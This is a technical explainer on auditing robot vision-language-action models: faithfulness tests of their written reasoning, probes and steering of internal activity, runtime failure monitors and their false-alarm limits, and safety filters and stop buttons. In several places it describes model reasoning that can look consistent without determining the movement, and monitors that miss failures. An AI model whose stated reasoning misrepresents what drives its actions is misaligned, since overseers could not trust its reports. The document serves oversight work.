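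To test whether the words had an effect, an auditor can rerun the model on the recorded images with different instructions, without moving the arm. The auditor would use the original order, a blank instruction, and one that names the stove as the destination. For a model that takes speech directly, the auditor would change the audio instead. Using the same random seed each time keeps chance differences out of the comparison. If the model outputs almost the same movements in all three cases, the words had little influence at that moment.

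When the gripper is already lowering the cup onto the tray, most instructions would lead to the same next movement, so the auditor should also test images from before the arm started moving toward the tray. A difference between the outputs shows that the words had some effect, but not that the model understood them. To learn where the cup would have ended up, the auditor needs complete runs in a simulator or on the robot, with several seeds for each instruction.

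Developers can run similar tests before selling a robot. Hou and Zhao point out that if a scene has k possible tasks, a model that ignores language can succeed in at most 1/k of them. That limit is 25 per cent for a scene with four equally frequent tasks, but 100 per cent for a scene with one, so even a perfect score on a one-task scene does not show whether the robot follows instructions.

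## Whether written reasoning and internal activity explain the motion

If a VLA puts a cup on the stove, rerunning it with other instructions can show whether the words had an effect, but not why the arm went where it did. Because the VLA gives auditors no plan to inspect, researchers have tried training it to write out its reasoning before the robot moves, or reading the activity inside its network. The auditor then has to find out whether that reasoning or activity affected the movement.

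### How a robot model learns to write its reasoning

Embodied chain of thought is text that a robot model writes about its plan before it outputs a movement. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence: the model restates the task, writes a plan, names the current sub-task, gives a short move command and lists the objects it sees. For the kitchen order, the sub-task might be "lift the cup" and the move command "move down". Because the movement comes last, it can depend on all the text before it, but it doesn't have to.

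Robot demonstrations rarely come with written reasoning, so developers have other models write it afterwards. Duan and colleagues used one model to describe the scenes and a language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to write reasoning for successful demonstrations. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, gave Google's Gemini videos of demonstrations and had it divide each one into sub-tasks, then checked the results by hand. They trained the VLA π0 to write the whole plan, the steps it has completed and the next step. The training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

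total error = λ × text error + (1 − λ) × movement error

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The text error is small when the text resembles the annotations, and the movement error is small when the movement resembles the demonstration. Neither term directly penalises a model whose movement does not depend on its own text. The annotations are also one system's explanations of somebody else's movements, so the robot model learns to write plausible accounts of such movements.

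Writing out its reasoning slows the robot. In Duan and colleagues' simulated tests, the original method needed about 5.0 seconds for each movement. Only about 8 per cent of the plan's text changes from one step to the next, so they reused old text and generated the parts in parallel, which cut the delay to 2.2 seconds. A second version outputs the movement without waiting for the new text and needs 0.7 seconds. Average success rose from 70.3 per cent with the original method to 80.0 per cent with the first version and 77.5 per cent with the second. With the second version, however, the text logged beside a movement may be newer than the text the model used to produce it, so an auditor needs the older text.

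### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually determined the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. For example, listing the cup, the tray and the stove might help a network aim its gripper, even if the written plan names the tray and the network moves to the stove because of a pattern learned in training. Faithful reasoning can also accompany a bad movement. If a robot writes that the stove is the tray and then puts the cup there because of that mistake, the text shows an auditor the cause of the error.

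The strictest test is to change the written reasoning and observe the movement. In a self-driving example from Foutter and colleagues, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must make the car plan a right turn. For the kitchen robot, an auditor would replace "tray" with "stove" in the written plan and leave the image and the spoken order unchanged. If the arm still heads for the tray, that part of the text did not determine where it went. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical to train for directly, and most published tests measure something weaker.

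### Forcing a movement before the reasoning is complete

Duan and colleagues interrupt the reasoning after each part and force the model to output a movement immediately. They call the result action faithfulness:

AFᵢ = sum of the absolute differences between the movement forced after i parts and the final movement

Suppose the final movement is 3 centimetres left and 1 down. If the model is forced to move without reasoning and goes 2.5 centimetres left and 1 down, the score is 0.5, and the text evidently made little difference. If it goes 2 centimetres right and 1 down, the score is 5. A high score suggests that the movement depended on text the model had not yet written when it was forced to move.

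Across 1,000 steps of simulated tasks, the score was notably low when the model had written no reasoning. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they built on OpenVLA, which had already learned to move without reasoning. The fastest version of their method generally scored lower than the original, probably because its text lags behind its movements.

A low score with no reasoning casts doubt on the measure. If each part of the text steadily shaped the movement, the forced movement should be furthest from the final one at the start and get closer with every part. Instead, it starts close, which suggests that some of the later distance comes from interrupting the model, a situation it was not trained on. A high score also does not show that the model used the meaning of the text. The word "tray" could change a movement without sending the gripper towards the tray.

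### Comparing the stated plan with the outcome

Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean whether a movement achieves what the written plan describes. In one of their examples, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the gripper picks up the cream cheese. In one of their tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out.

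Their method checks this before the robot moves. After the model writes its next step, it generates several candidate movements. A simulator predicts where each would lead, and a separate vision-language model picks the one whose outcome best matches the step. The robot carries out only that movement. This improved success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks, and by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways.

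For an auditor, this works much like the plan checkers described earlier, with the robot's own text as the specification. The log could record that the system rejected three movements because they would have taken the wrong object. But the check needs a good prediction of each movement's outcome. Wu and colleagues could get one by running copies of their simulated scene, which is not possible with a real kitchen. Like the plan checkers, the method also cannot detect an error in its specification.

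A match between the written plan and the movement does not show that the plan caused the movement, because a robot that always puts cups on the tray would match a plan to put a cup there even if it ignored the plan.

### Checking each link with Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues (July 2026) argue that comparing only the end of the reasoning with the movement misses errors earlier on. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and then outputs a path. They check five pairs for consistency:

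1. the camera image and the description
2. the description and the justification
3. the justification and the manoeuvre
4. the manoeuvre and the path
5. the justification and the path

The fifth pair catches cases where a vague manoeuvre such as "yield" fits the path but the stated reason does not. A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs are consistent.

To automate this, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro label a large set of traces, some with inserted contradictions, and trained a smaller model called Pinocchio on the labels. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87 per cent, averaged over consistent and inconsistent pairs.

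They then trained copies of one driving model with different rewards, using only scenes from the United States, and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance from an expert's path, given here as a percentage of the starting model's error.

| What the additional training rewarded | Path error (%) | Fully consistent traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 100 | 27.7 |
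| Accurate path | 68 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning that resembles an expert's | 70 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning from which the final path is predictable | 91 | 25.0 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 71 | 61.4 |

Training a model that generates statements and movements together can evidently improve both. Even rewarding only the path made the reasoning more consistent, and adding Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 percentage points while making the path slightly less accurate. But Gemini also graded the final test, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to produce reasoning that Gemini rates as consistent. Nearly 40% of traces still contained at least one contradiction.

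A model can drive better without reasoning better, though. In a separate comparison, a person judged 200 pairs of responses that Alpamayo, an existing driving model, gave before and after training that rewarded its performance. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

To test how models handle rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The Pinocchio-trained model reacted to the hazard and gave it as the reason in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. Both results are poor, and the difference, about five scenes compared with three, is too small to show which model is better.

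Foutter and colleagues state the main limit, which is that a model can write a fully consistent trace while computing the movement without using the text. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence for a piece of reasoning, although inconsistency is good evidence against it. The study also concerns driving rather than robot arms, and it does not test how errors build up once the car is moving.

### Reasoning in vectors that nobody can read

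Some developers are abandoning written reasoning. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot, because a step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many separate movements and gives little detail about the next one. Their model instead produces several rows of numbers, called continuous thoughts, and generates the movement from them without ever converting them into words.

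They describe this reasoning as "verifiable", which could mislead an auditor. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the correct movement using the first copy's thoughts. This tests whether another copy can use the thoughts, but doesn't show that a person can understand them. The movement generator also receives the image and the instruction, so the thoughts may omit some of what determined the movement.

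The change raised average success on a set of altered LIBERO tasks from 58.0 per cent for π0.5 to 64.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from moved objects (26.8 to 39.3 per cent) and changed tasks (24.8 to 37.1 per cent), which are difficult for a robot that repeats familiar movements. If results like these hold up, developers will have a commercial reason to remove the readable text, and auditors will have to rely on inspecting the network's internal activity.

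### What a probe can find

At each layer, a network turns every token into a new row of numbers, often thousands of them. These numbers are its internal activity. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from them. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum:

score for "tray" = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activity values, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on recorded commands with known targets. They then test the probe on new commands. If it identifies the target nearly every time, the target is called "linearly decodable".

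*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applied such probes to π0.5 and to GR00T N1.7, another VLA. The probes identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy, both before and after further training, but the robots did not reliably go to that object. Complete loss of the target's identity therefore cannot explain the failures. However, the probes read activity at the instruction's own tokens. Detecting the word "cup" where the network has just processed it is fairly easy, and does not show that the network has located the cup in the image.

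Even information about the right place in the image could go unused. Take a network with only two activity numbers, where h₁ depends on the layout of the room and h₂ on the instruction, and suppose the arm moves according to

distance to the left = 4 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe that reads h₂ can identify the instruction perfectly. But changing h₂ does not affect the arm, because the weight on h₂ is zero. In real networks, which are much less tidy, a probe's accuracy also measures only what an outside observer can extract, and the rest of the network may not use that information.

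Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave VLAs correct, blank, negated and otherwise altered instructions in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, first released in March 2026. Probes of the models' internal activity identified the kind of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in every model that takes language. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. A robot can therefore do what it was told not to do even when its network's activity registers the negation.

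A readout of internal activity is more useful if it predicts what the robot will do. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examined cases in which an altered instruction made a VLA carry out another task from its training. A readout identified that task in 34 of 45 cases, while a prediction from the instruction's wording identified it in 22. An auditor could use such a readout to investigate which learned task the robot had carried out instead, though it was wrong in about a quarter of cases.

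### Sparse autoencoders and the names people give to features

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time, without labels. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained one that turns 4,096 activity numbers from OpenVLA into 32,768 possible features and keeps about 64 of them for each token. A second step rebuilds the original activity from those 64:

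rebuilt activity = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Each z is the strength of a feature, and each d is the fixed pattern that the feature adds. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as contact with an object.

A close approximation of a model's internal activity can still omit details the model needs to complete its task. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activity in OpenVLA's last layer with an approximation that captured 99.5 per cent of its variation, the success rate fell from 68.0 to 34.8 per cent. At a middle layer, an approximation that captured 99.9 per cent reduced it to zero. Like VLAS, OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from a set of bins, so a small error can select a different bin, and the errors build up during the task. π0.5, which has no bins, still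 succeeded in at least about 96 per cent of runs.

The features come without names. With a language model, researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature to interpret it, but a robot's output is a series of movements. Jin and colleagues therefore started from key points in the gripper's path. They grouped similar points by image, position and timing, and looked for features whose activity changed there. A vision-language model described some of the groups in words such as "approach" or "release".

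Those words describe the event, not the feature. A feature that activates as the gripper closes on a cup could represent contact, low height or the end of a downward movement, which all occur together on ordinary runs. Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. An auditor who reads "cup contact feature active" in a report is reading an interpretation, and should ask which other explanations its author tested.

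### Steering with features and neurons

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change it during a task. Jin and colleagues multiply its strength by α and leave the rest of the activity alone:

new activity = old activity + (α − 1) × z × d

Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, and values above 1 amplify it. In OpenVLA, switching off one event-related feature at a time reduced the average success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent, while switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect. So the events helped identify features that influence the robot.

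In π0.5, switching off single features in the part of the network that processes images and language reduced success by at most 2.8 percentage points. In the action expert, the part that generates movements, switching off a highly ranked feature usually reduced success to nearly zero. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, since switching off features chosen only for being active did just as much damage. The drop in success therefore doesn't explain how the robot chose between the tray and the stove.

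Amplifying features had more specific effects. With α at 1.5, two features made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher on average, and all 50 runs still succeeded. One of the two features came from the random sample, which suggests that the ranking misses some useful features.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied single neurons. Each of these neurons adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity, and that pattern can be translated into a list of words using the network's vocabulary. Many neurons' lists still had recognisable themes after the network was trained on robot movements. A theme counted as present if people judged that at least 4 of the top 30 words followed a common pattern.

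The researchers then chose groups of neurons with themes such as "fast" and "slow" and held their activity at a fixed value. In simulation, the "fast" groups moved OpenVLA's gripper 27.7 per cent further on average than the "slow" ones. The researchers also tested a version of π0 on a real arm, with ten runs per setting. The "low" group produced the lowest path and the "slow" group the slowest movement, but the results for "high" and "fast" were much like those with no intervention. In the speed test, the arm made only the unaltered movements, while the computer calculated what the altered ones would have been.

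Häon and colleagues concede that a group of neurons labelled "slow" could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. They show that some named groups can influence speed and height. Their experiments did not test how the model selects a target, so an auditor who wants to know why the arm moved to the stove needs other evidence.

### Blocking the routes to the movement

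Another kind of intervention cuts a connection inside the network. A VLA first processes the image and instruction together, then draws on both to generate a movement. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked these connections one at a time and ran 200 simulated episodes for each setting and group of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the "goal" tasks, the scene alone does not reveal which task is meant.

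| Blocked connection | π0.5, goal tasks | π0.5, long tasks | OpenVLA, goal tasks | OpenVLA, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 93.5 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| From text to movement | 96.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From image to movement | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Between image and text | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between image and text, and from text to movement | 10.5 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

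On the goal tasks, π0.5 did not need direct access to the text while generating the movement. Success collapsed when image and text could not mix beforehand, so the model still used the instruction. The instruction apparently reached the movement through the image tokens, after the network had combined them with the words. OpenVLA needed direct access to the text, so a finding about how the instruction reaches the movement in one model does not carry over to the other.

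An auditor should be cautious about a claim that a robot "needs" a connection because it fails when that connection is blocked. On the long tasks, blocking the mixing of image and text reduced π0.5's success to zero, but when Shi and colleagues also blocked the route from text to movement, success rose to 71.5 per cent. The first block had probably left the model with activity unlike anything in its training, and blocking more of the text removed the disturbance. Shi and colleagues limit their conclusions to what is necessary under their particular intervention.

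If blocking part of a network improves the robot's behaviour, the effect is harder to dismiss as damage. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moved the target object in 200 episodes, and π0.5 reached for it in only 29. Blocking the route through the image tokens reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64. The network had evidently linked the name to the object, but a shortcut from the instruction to a familiar movement often overrode that link. The shortcut explains only part of the failure, because π0.5 still missed the object in 136 of the 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked.

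### Transplanting activity from another task

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot had a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the movement followed the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, excluding moments when the two tasks called for nearly the same movement. On a real arm, inserted activity made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random activity of the same strength did so in 1 of 48 runs.

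Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the inserted activity, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and sometimes closed its gripper on nothing. They conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

That conclusion seems too strong. The experiment replaced activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where very little computation remains before the network outputs a movement. Replaying that activity is almost the same as replaying the movement, which would take the arm to the object's old position. Without the inserted activity, the same arm went to the moved object. The experiment confirms that late activity in the action expert controls the arm, but it provides less evidence about how the network arrived at that activity.

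They also tested the choice of task more directly, by giving models no instruction and altering the activity where the instruction would have been. In four of five architectures, this restored the choice of the right goal, while random alterations and those taken from the wrong task did not. Here the information was both present and able to direct the robot, which a probe alone could not have shown.

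### What an auditor can do without the weights

Probes and interventions require access to the network's activity, and usually to its weights, the numbers set during training. If a manufacturer refuses this access, an outside auditor can still run the instruction-swap tests described earlier and test the written reasoning in similar ways.

If the robot writes its reasoning, the auditor can compare the text with the video and the recorded movements over many runs, using Foutter and colleagues' five pairs as a checklist. If the text names the tray while the arm carries the cup steadily to the stove, either the text did not determine the destination or a later step went wrong. The auditor can also change the condition that the text gives as a reason. For example, if the robot writes that it is taking a longer path because the burner is lit, the auditor can repeat the run with the burner off.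 If the robot takes the same path, the lit burner probably did not determine it.

Moving the tray is another simple test, and it requires no access to the network. Grant and colleagues describe a VLA that put a can of soup in a basket as trained, but dropped the can off the table when they moved the basket five centimetres. Some manufacturers might also let an auditor edit the written plan before the model generates its movement, which would allow the strict faithfulness test without revealing the weights.

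For deeper tests, the auditor has to ask the manufacturer to run the experiment. The auditor should choose the test cases and keep them secret until the manufacturer runs it. The auditor should also ask for the same experiment with random features or random activity, because a drop in success means little without that comparison. The outputs should match those of the robot under investigation, to show that the manufacturer tested the same model. Auditors can practise these methods on public models such as OpenVLA, but a manufacturer's further training may have changed what a feature does, so a label found in the public version needs testing again on the robot that moved the cup.

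## Detecting errors while the robot is moving

Two kinds of monitor run while the arm is moving. A failure monitor predicts whether the task is going wrong, so the robot can stop or call a person. A safety filter keeps the movement within physical limits, such as a minimum distance from the stove, whether or not the task is going well.

### How SAFE scores a run

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a failure monitor that reads a VLA's internal activity. To train it, they ran VLAs on a range of tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure, without marking when a failed run went wrong.

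Whenever the VLA generates movements, SAFE copies the activity of the final layer and condenses it into one row of numbers, e. A small network, g, reduces that row to a single number, and a function written σ squeezes the number into the range from 0 to 1. The simpler version of SAFE adds up the results as the run goes on:

score at time t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training raises this score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. Another version uses a network with a memory and produces a score between 0 and 1. Both versions take less than a millisecond per step, so they barely slow the robot.

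SAFE then needs a threshold. Because the simpler score accumulates, a value of 3 could be normal near the end of a long task and alarming near the start, so the threshold changes with time:

threshold at time t = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful calibration runs at that moment, and hₜ is a margin. SAFE sets the margin by conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help. If the developer accepts false alarms on a share α of successful runs, a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α. The calibration uses only successful runs, so it puts no limit on the share of failures that SAFE misses.

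On a real arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. They measured how well the scores separate failures from successes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The simpler version of SAFE reached 87 per cent on tasks it had trained on but only 64 per cent on new ones. A cruder method, which checks whether the current activity is closer to stored failures or stored successes, reached 80 and 60 per cent. The four-point difference on new tasks is smaller than the variation between choices of the three held-out tasks, so it is weak evidence that SAFE generalises better.

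On three of five test sets, SAFE also exceeded its promised false-alarm rate, raising false alarms on a larger share of successful runs than the chosen α allowed. The thresholds came from familiar tasks but the tests used new ones, a case the guarantee does not cover.

With one VLA in simulation, SAFE flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first step, long before a person watching the video would have intervened. Such an early warning is useful for stopping the robot, but an auditor can learn little from it about the cause, because almost nothing has happened yet. The VLA's internal activity may only show that the starting scene is difficult. The time at which a person would intervene is also uncertain, since a robot that freezes for two seconds may still recover.

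An auditor should also check how long the test runs lasted. In the LIBERO simulator, a run ends when the robot succeeds, but a failed run continues until time is up. A monitor that only counted seconds would therefore appear to detect failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing the runs of each task over the same length of time.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 tasks and 20 of them fail. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of failures and falsely alarms on 5 per cent of good runs gives

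0.90 × 20 = 18 true alarms

0.05 × 980 = 49 false alarms

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, are true, and the monitor misses two failures. If the same monitor were used on 1,000 runs, half of which failed, as in Gu and colleagues' real-arm data, it would give 450 true and 25 false alarms, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be true. A manufacturer could therefore honestly report 95 per cent for a robot whose owner finds that only 27 per cent of alarms are true. An auditor needs the false-alarm rate on good runs and the failure rate in actual use, as well as the share of alarms that were correct in a test.

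Whether 49 false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Hardly anyone will mind if the arm pauses for a second, but a carer who is called from another room may soon start ignoring the alarms. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent of good runs would leave about 10, but the stricter threshold would probably also miss more than two failures.

### Monitors that use other signals

SAFE needs recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do without them by combining two signals. The first is how far the VLA's final-layer activity lies from its activity on its own training demonstrations. For a single activity value, the distance would be

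distance = ((current value − training average) / training spread)²

The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, does this for many values at once and accounts for which of them normally vary together. Some VLAs start each movement from random numbers, which would make the comparison less precise, so VLA-FAIL uses the same random numbers every time it measures the activity.

The other signal is disagreement between successive plans. A VLA typically outputs a chunk of movements, carries out the first part and then generates a new chunk that overlaps the rest of the old one. If the old chunk puts the gripper over the tray in half a second and the new one puts it 8 centimetres to the right at the same moment, something may be wrong. VLA-FAIL divides the disagreement by the speed of the movement, because 8 centimetres matters more during a slow, precise placement. It also averages the disagreement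 over time, because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason. It raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold.

Disagreement between chunks detects failures well when the arm jerks about, while distance from the training data works better when the robot repeats an action endlessly or falls back on a default movement. Seligmann and colleagues tested the two signals together on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. They measured precision (the share of alarms that are true), averaged over all levels of detection. This score ranged across tasks from 0.63 to 0.96 for π0.5 and from 0.86 to 1.00 for a smaller VLA. The score depends on how often each robot failed, so the difference does not prove that the smaller VLA is easier to monitor.

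They also measured how early the alarms came, counting missed failures as detected at the end of the run. Averaged over thresholds, π0.5's failures were detected between 10 and 49 per cent of the way through the run, depending on the task. The monitor added 1 millisecond to π0.5's computing time of 77 milliseconds.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) addresses a different weakness of SAFE. If a robot drops the cup in the last second of a run, SAFE's training labels the whole run as a failure, including the part that went well. Ma and colleagues instead aim to detect at each moment whether the robot is failing, which is also more useful to someone looking for the cause.

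Labelling every moment by hand is slow, so the method starts with automatic labels, which mark a moment as suspicious if successive chunks disagree or the movements are large. A small network learns to predict these labels from the VLA's internal activity. People then label, moment by moment, only the 15 per cent of runs from familiar tasks on which the network is least certain, and the network trains again on their labels.

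The table shows how well the scores separated failing moments from normal ones on new simulated tasks, measured as AUC in per cent. All three monitors use the same simple type of network.

| VLA | SAFE | Automatic labels only | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76.6 | 30.7 | 90.5 |
| π0-FAST | 81.9 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.7 | 61.3 | 63.0 |

With automatic labels alone, the monitor for π0 did much worse than guessing, probably because of how π0 fails. Ma and colleagues observed that it often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, so its successive chunks are consistent and the failure is labelled as normal. π0-FAST more often swings its arm about, which is labelled as abnormal. The human labels corrected the mistake for π0, but an auditor should check how a particular robot usually fails before trusting a monitor that detects failure from erratic movement.

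At its best threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was slightly earlier than the average time at which a person judged that the failure had begun, though the alarm may have come later in some runs. FailureSpot had no advantage on OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time and so has no overlapping chunks to compare. All of these tests were in simulation.

A progress probe, which estimates how much of the task is complete, could detect the repeated grasps more directly. Developers can train it on successful runs alone by labelling each moment with the share of the run that has passed. The robot raises an alarm if the estimate stops rising. This would help detect a stuck robot, but it might miss a cup moving smoothly towards the stove, because that could look like steady progress.

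### When the scene or the wording changes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) measured how well SAFE works on unfamiliar scenes and wording by calibrating it under one set of conditions and testing it under others, such as new objects, different lighting and reworded commands. They then tried to make SAFE more reliable by adding altered runs to the data used to train it and set its threshold. They made these runs in simulation by placing extra objects in the scene or having a language model reword the instruction, then running the VLA again and labelling the result.

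They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table shows its average over nine settings of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and adds the score of a monitor that raises an alarm on every run.

| Robot | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
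| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE in every row. But for π0 on the real arm, both scored below a monitor that always raises an alarm. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, and it scores well here only because more than half of the runs failed. A higher F1 score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more useful monitor.

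The average also hides two opposite problems, which are visible in the results for α = 0.1. At that setting, a monitor should raise false alarms on at most 10 per cent of successful runs. In the simulated tests with π0, both monitors caught nearly every failure. Together with the F1 scores, this implies that SAFE raised false alarms on about 27 per cent of successful runs and SAFECAST on about 13 per cent. On the real arm, both monitors missed most failures. The F1 scores there (0.17 and 0.30) imply that SAFE caught roughly one failure in ten and SAFECAST one in five. A change of conditions can therefore make the same kind of monitor raise too many false alarms or miss most failures, and a developer who sees only the chosen α cannot tell which has happened.

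Using the altered runs for training but not for setting the threshold worked even better for π0 on the real arm, with an average F1 of 0.58. When Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied the lighting, table surface and grammar, the monitor generally did worse than with only extra objects and simple rewording. Training the monitor in simulation and setting its threshold with altered runs on the real arm gave a higher F1 than using only real runs (0.52 against 0.48), which is useful because simulated failures are easy to produce. The researchers acknowledge that none of these methods restores the conformal guarantee.

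In a side experiment resembling the kitchen order, the researchers told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, where it had learned to put the bowl. Its success rate fell from over 90 per cent on the ordinary task to between 50 and 60 per cent. Adding such runs to the monitor's training did not generally improve failure detection.

### Keeping the arm inside a safe region

A safety filter does not have to predict whether the task will succeed. It checks each movement command against a limit and changes the command if necessary. A common way to do this is a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers choose h so that it is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. To keep the gripper at least 10 centimetres from a hot stove, they could use

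h(x) = distance from gripper to stove − 10 cm

The safe set is every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. Checking only whether the gripper is still inside that set would be too late, because a fast arm cannot stop at the boundary. The filter therefore also limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The engineers choose k, which is a positive number. Suppose k is 2 per second and the gripper is 16 centimetres from the stove, so that h is 6 centimetres. The gripper may then approach the stove at up to 12 centimetres a second. At 11 centimetres from the stove the limit is 2 centimetres a second, and at 10 centimetres it is zero. If h starts at or above zero and the condition always holds, h can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

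The filter should interfere as little as possible, so it looks for the command closest to the one the policy asked for:

minimise (filtered command − policy's command)², while keeping the rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If the VLA commands 20 centimetres a second towards the stove and 5 upwards, the filter in this example reduces the speed towards the stove to 12 and leaves the upward speed unchanged. The calculation is small enough for a computer to repeat many times a second. The filter does not depend on how the VLA arrived at its command, so it is one of the few checks that work equally well on a readable planner and on a single network.

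The filter can guarantee that the arm stays within its limits, but only if the arm carries out the filtered command accurately and the software repeats the calculation often enough. If there are several limits, some command must also satisfy all of them. There may be no such command if a person reaches in from one side while the stove is on the other, so the robot needs a fallback. The filter can also leave the arm stuck at the boundary if the VLA keeps commanding motion towards the stove and the filter keeps cancelling it.

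The most important condition is correct sensing. If the camera software places the stove 12 centimetres further away than it is, the filter will let the gripper move 2 centimetres past the stove's real edge while h still appears to be zero. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the 10-centimetre limit, but that doesn't help if the software fails to detect the stove. The distance also has to include whatever the robot is holding. A cup that sticks out 6 centimetres beyond the gripper could come within 4 centimetres of the stove without violating the limit.

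As with an edited plan, the trace should contain the command before and after filtering, along with the value of h and the distance measurement used to calculate it. Otherwise, an auditor could wrongly attribute a strange detour around the stove to the VLA.

### Speed, force and the stop button

Speed and force limits are simpler and do not need a map of the kitchen. A speed limit caps how fast the joints or the gripper may move. This shortens the arm's stopping distance and reduces the energy of a collision, which grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A force limit stops the arm when a wrist sensor or the motor current indicates that it is pushing too hard. It can act only after contact, so it complements the speed limit.

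These limits should run on a controller separate from the computer that runs the VLA. Otherwise, one software crash could disable both the policy and the limits. The controller can also check for a regular signal from the VLA's computer and stop the arm if the signal is missing for, say, a tenth of a second.

A person also needs a way to stop the robot without going through the language model. VoiceGuard's "stop" command bypasses the model, but any spoken command still depends on a microphone and a recogniser, and a running tap could drown it out. A button wired to the motor controller doesn't need a microphone or a recogniser. An auditor can check whether the button is independent of the VLA by testing it with the VLA's computer switched off.

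Stopping a robot can also cause harm. If the arm freezes while holding a plastic cup over a lit burner, the cup may melt. If the stop cuts power to everything, the gripper may open and drop the cup. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether the arm should brake with the motors still powered and whether the gripper should stay closed. They must also decide how the robot may start again, because an arm that resumes as soon as someone releases the stop button could repeat the movement that made them press it.

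### A gentle movement to the wrong place

Suppose the robot slowly lowers the cup onto a cold stove, although the speaker told it not to. It stays below its speed limit and never pushes hard enough to trigger the force limit. A barrier around the stove would prevent the movement, but engineers would probably activate the barrier only when a burner is hot, since a kitchen robot sometimes has to put pans on the stove.

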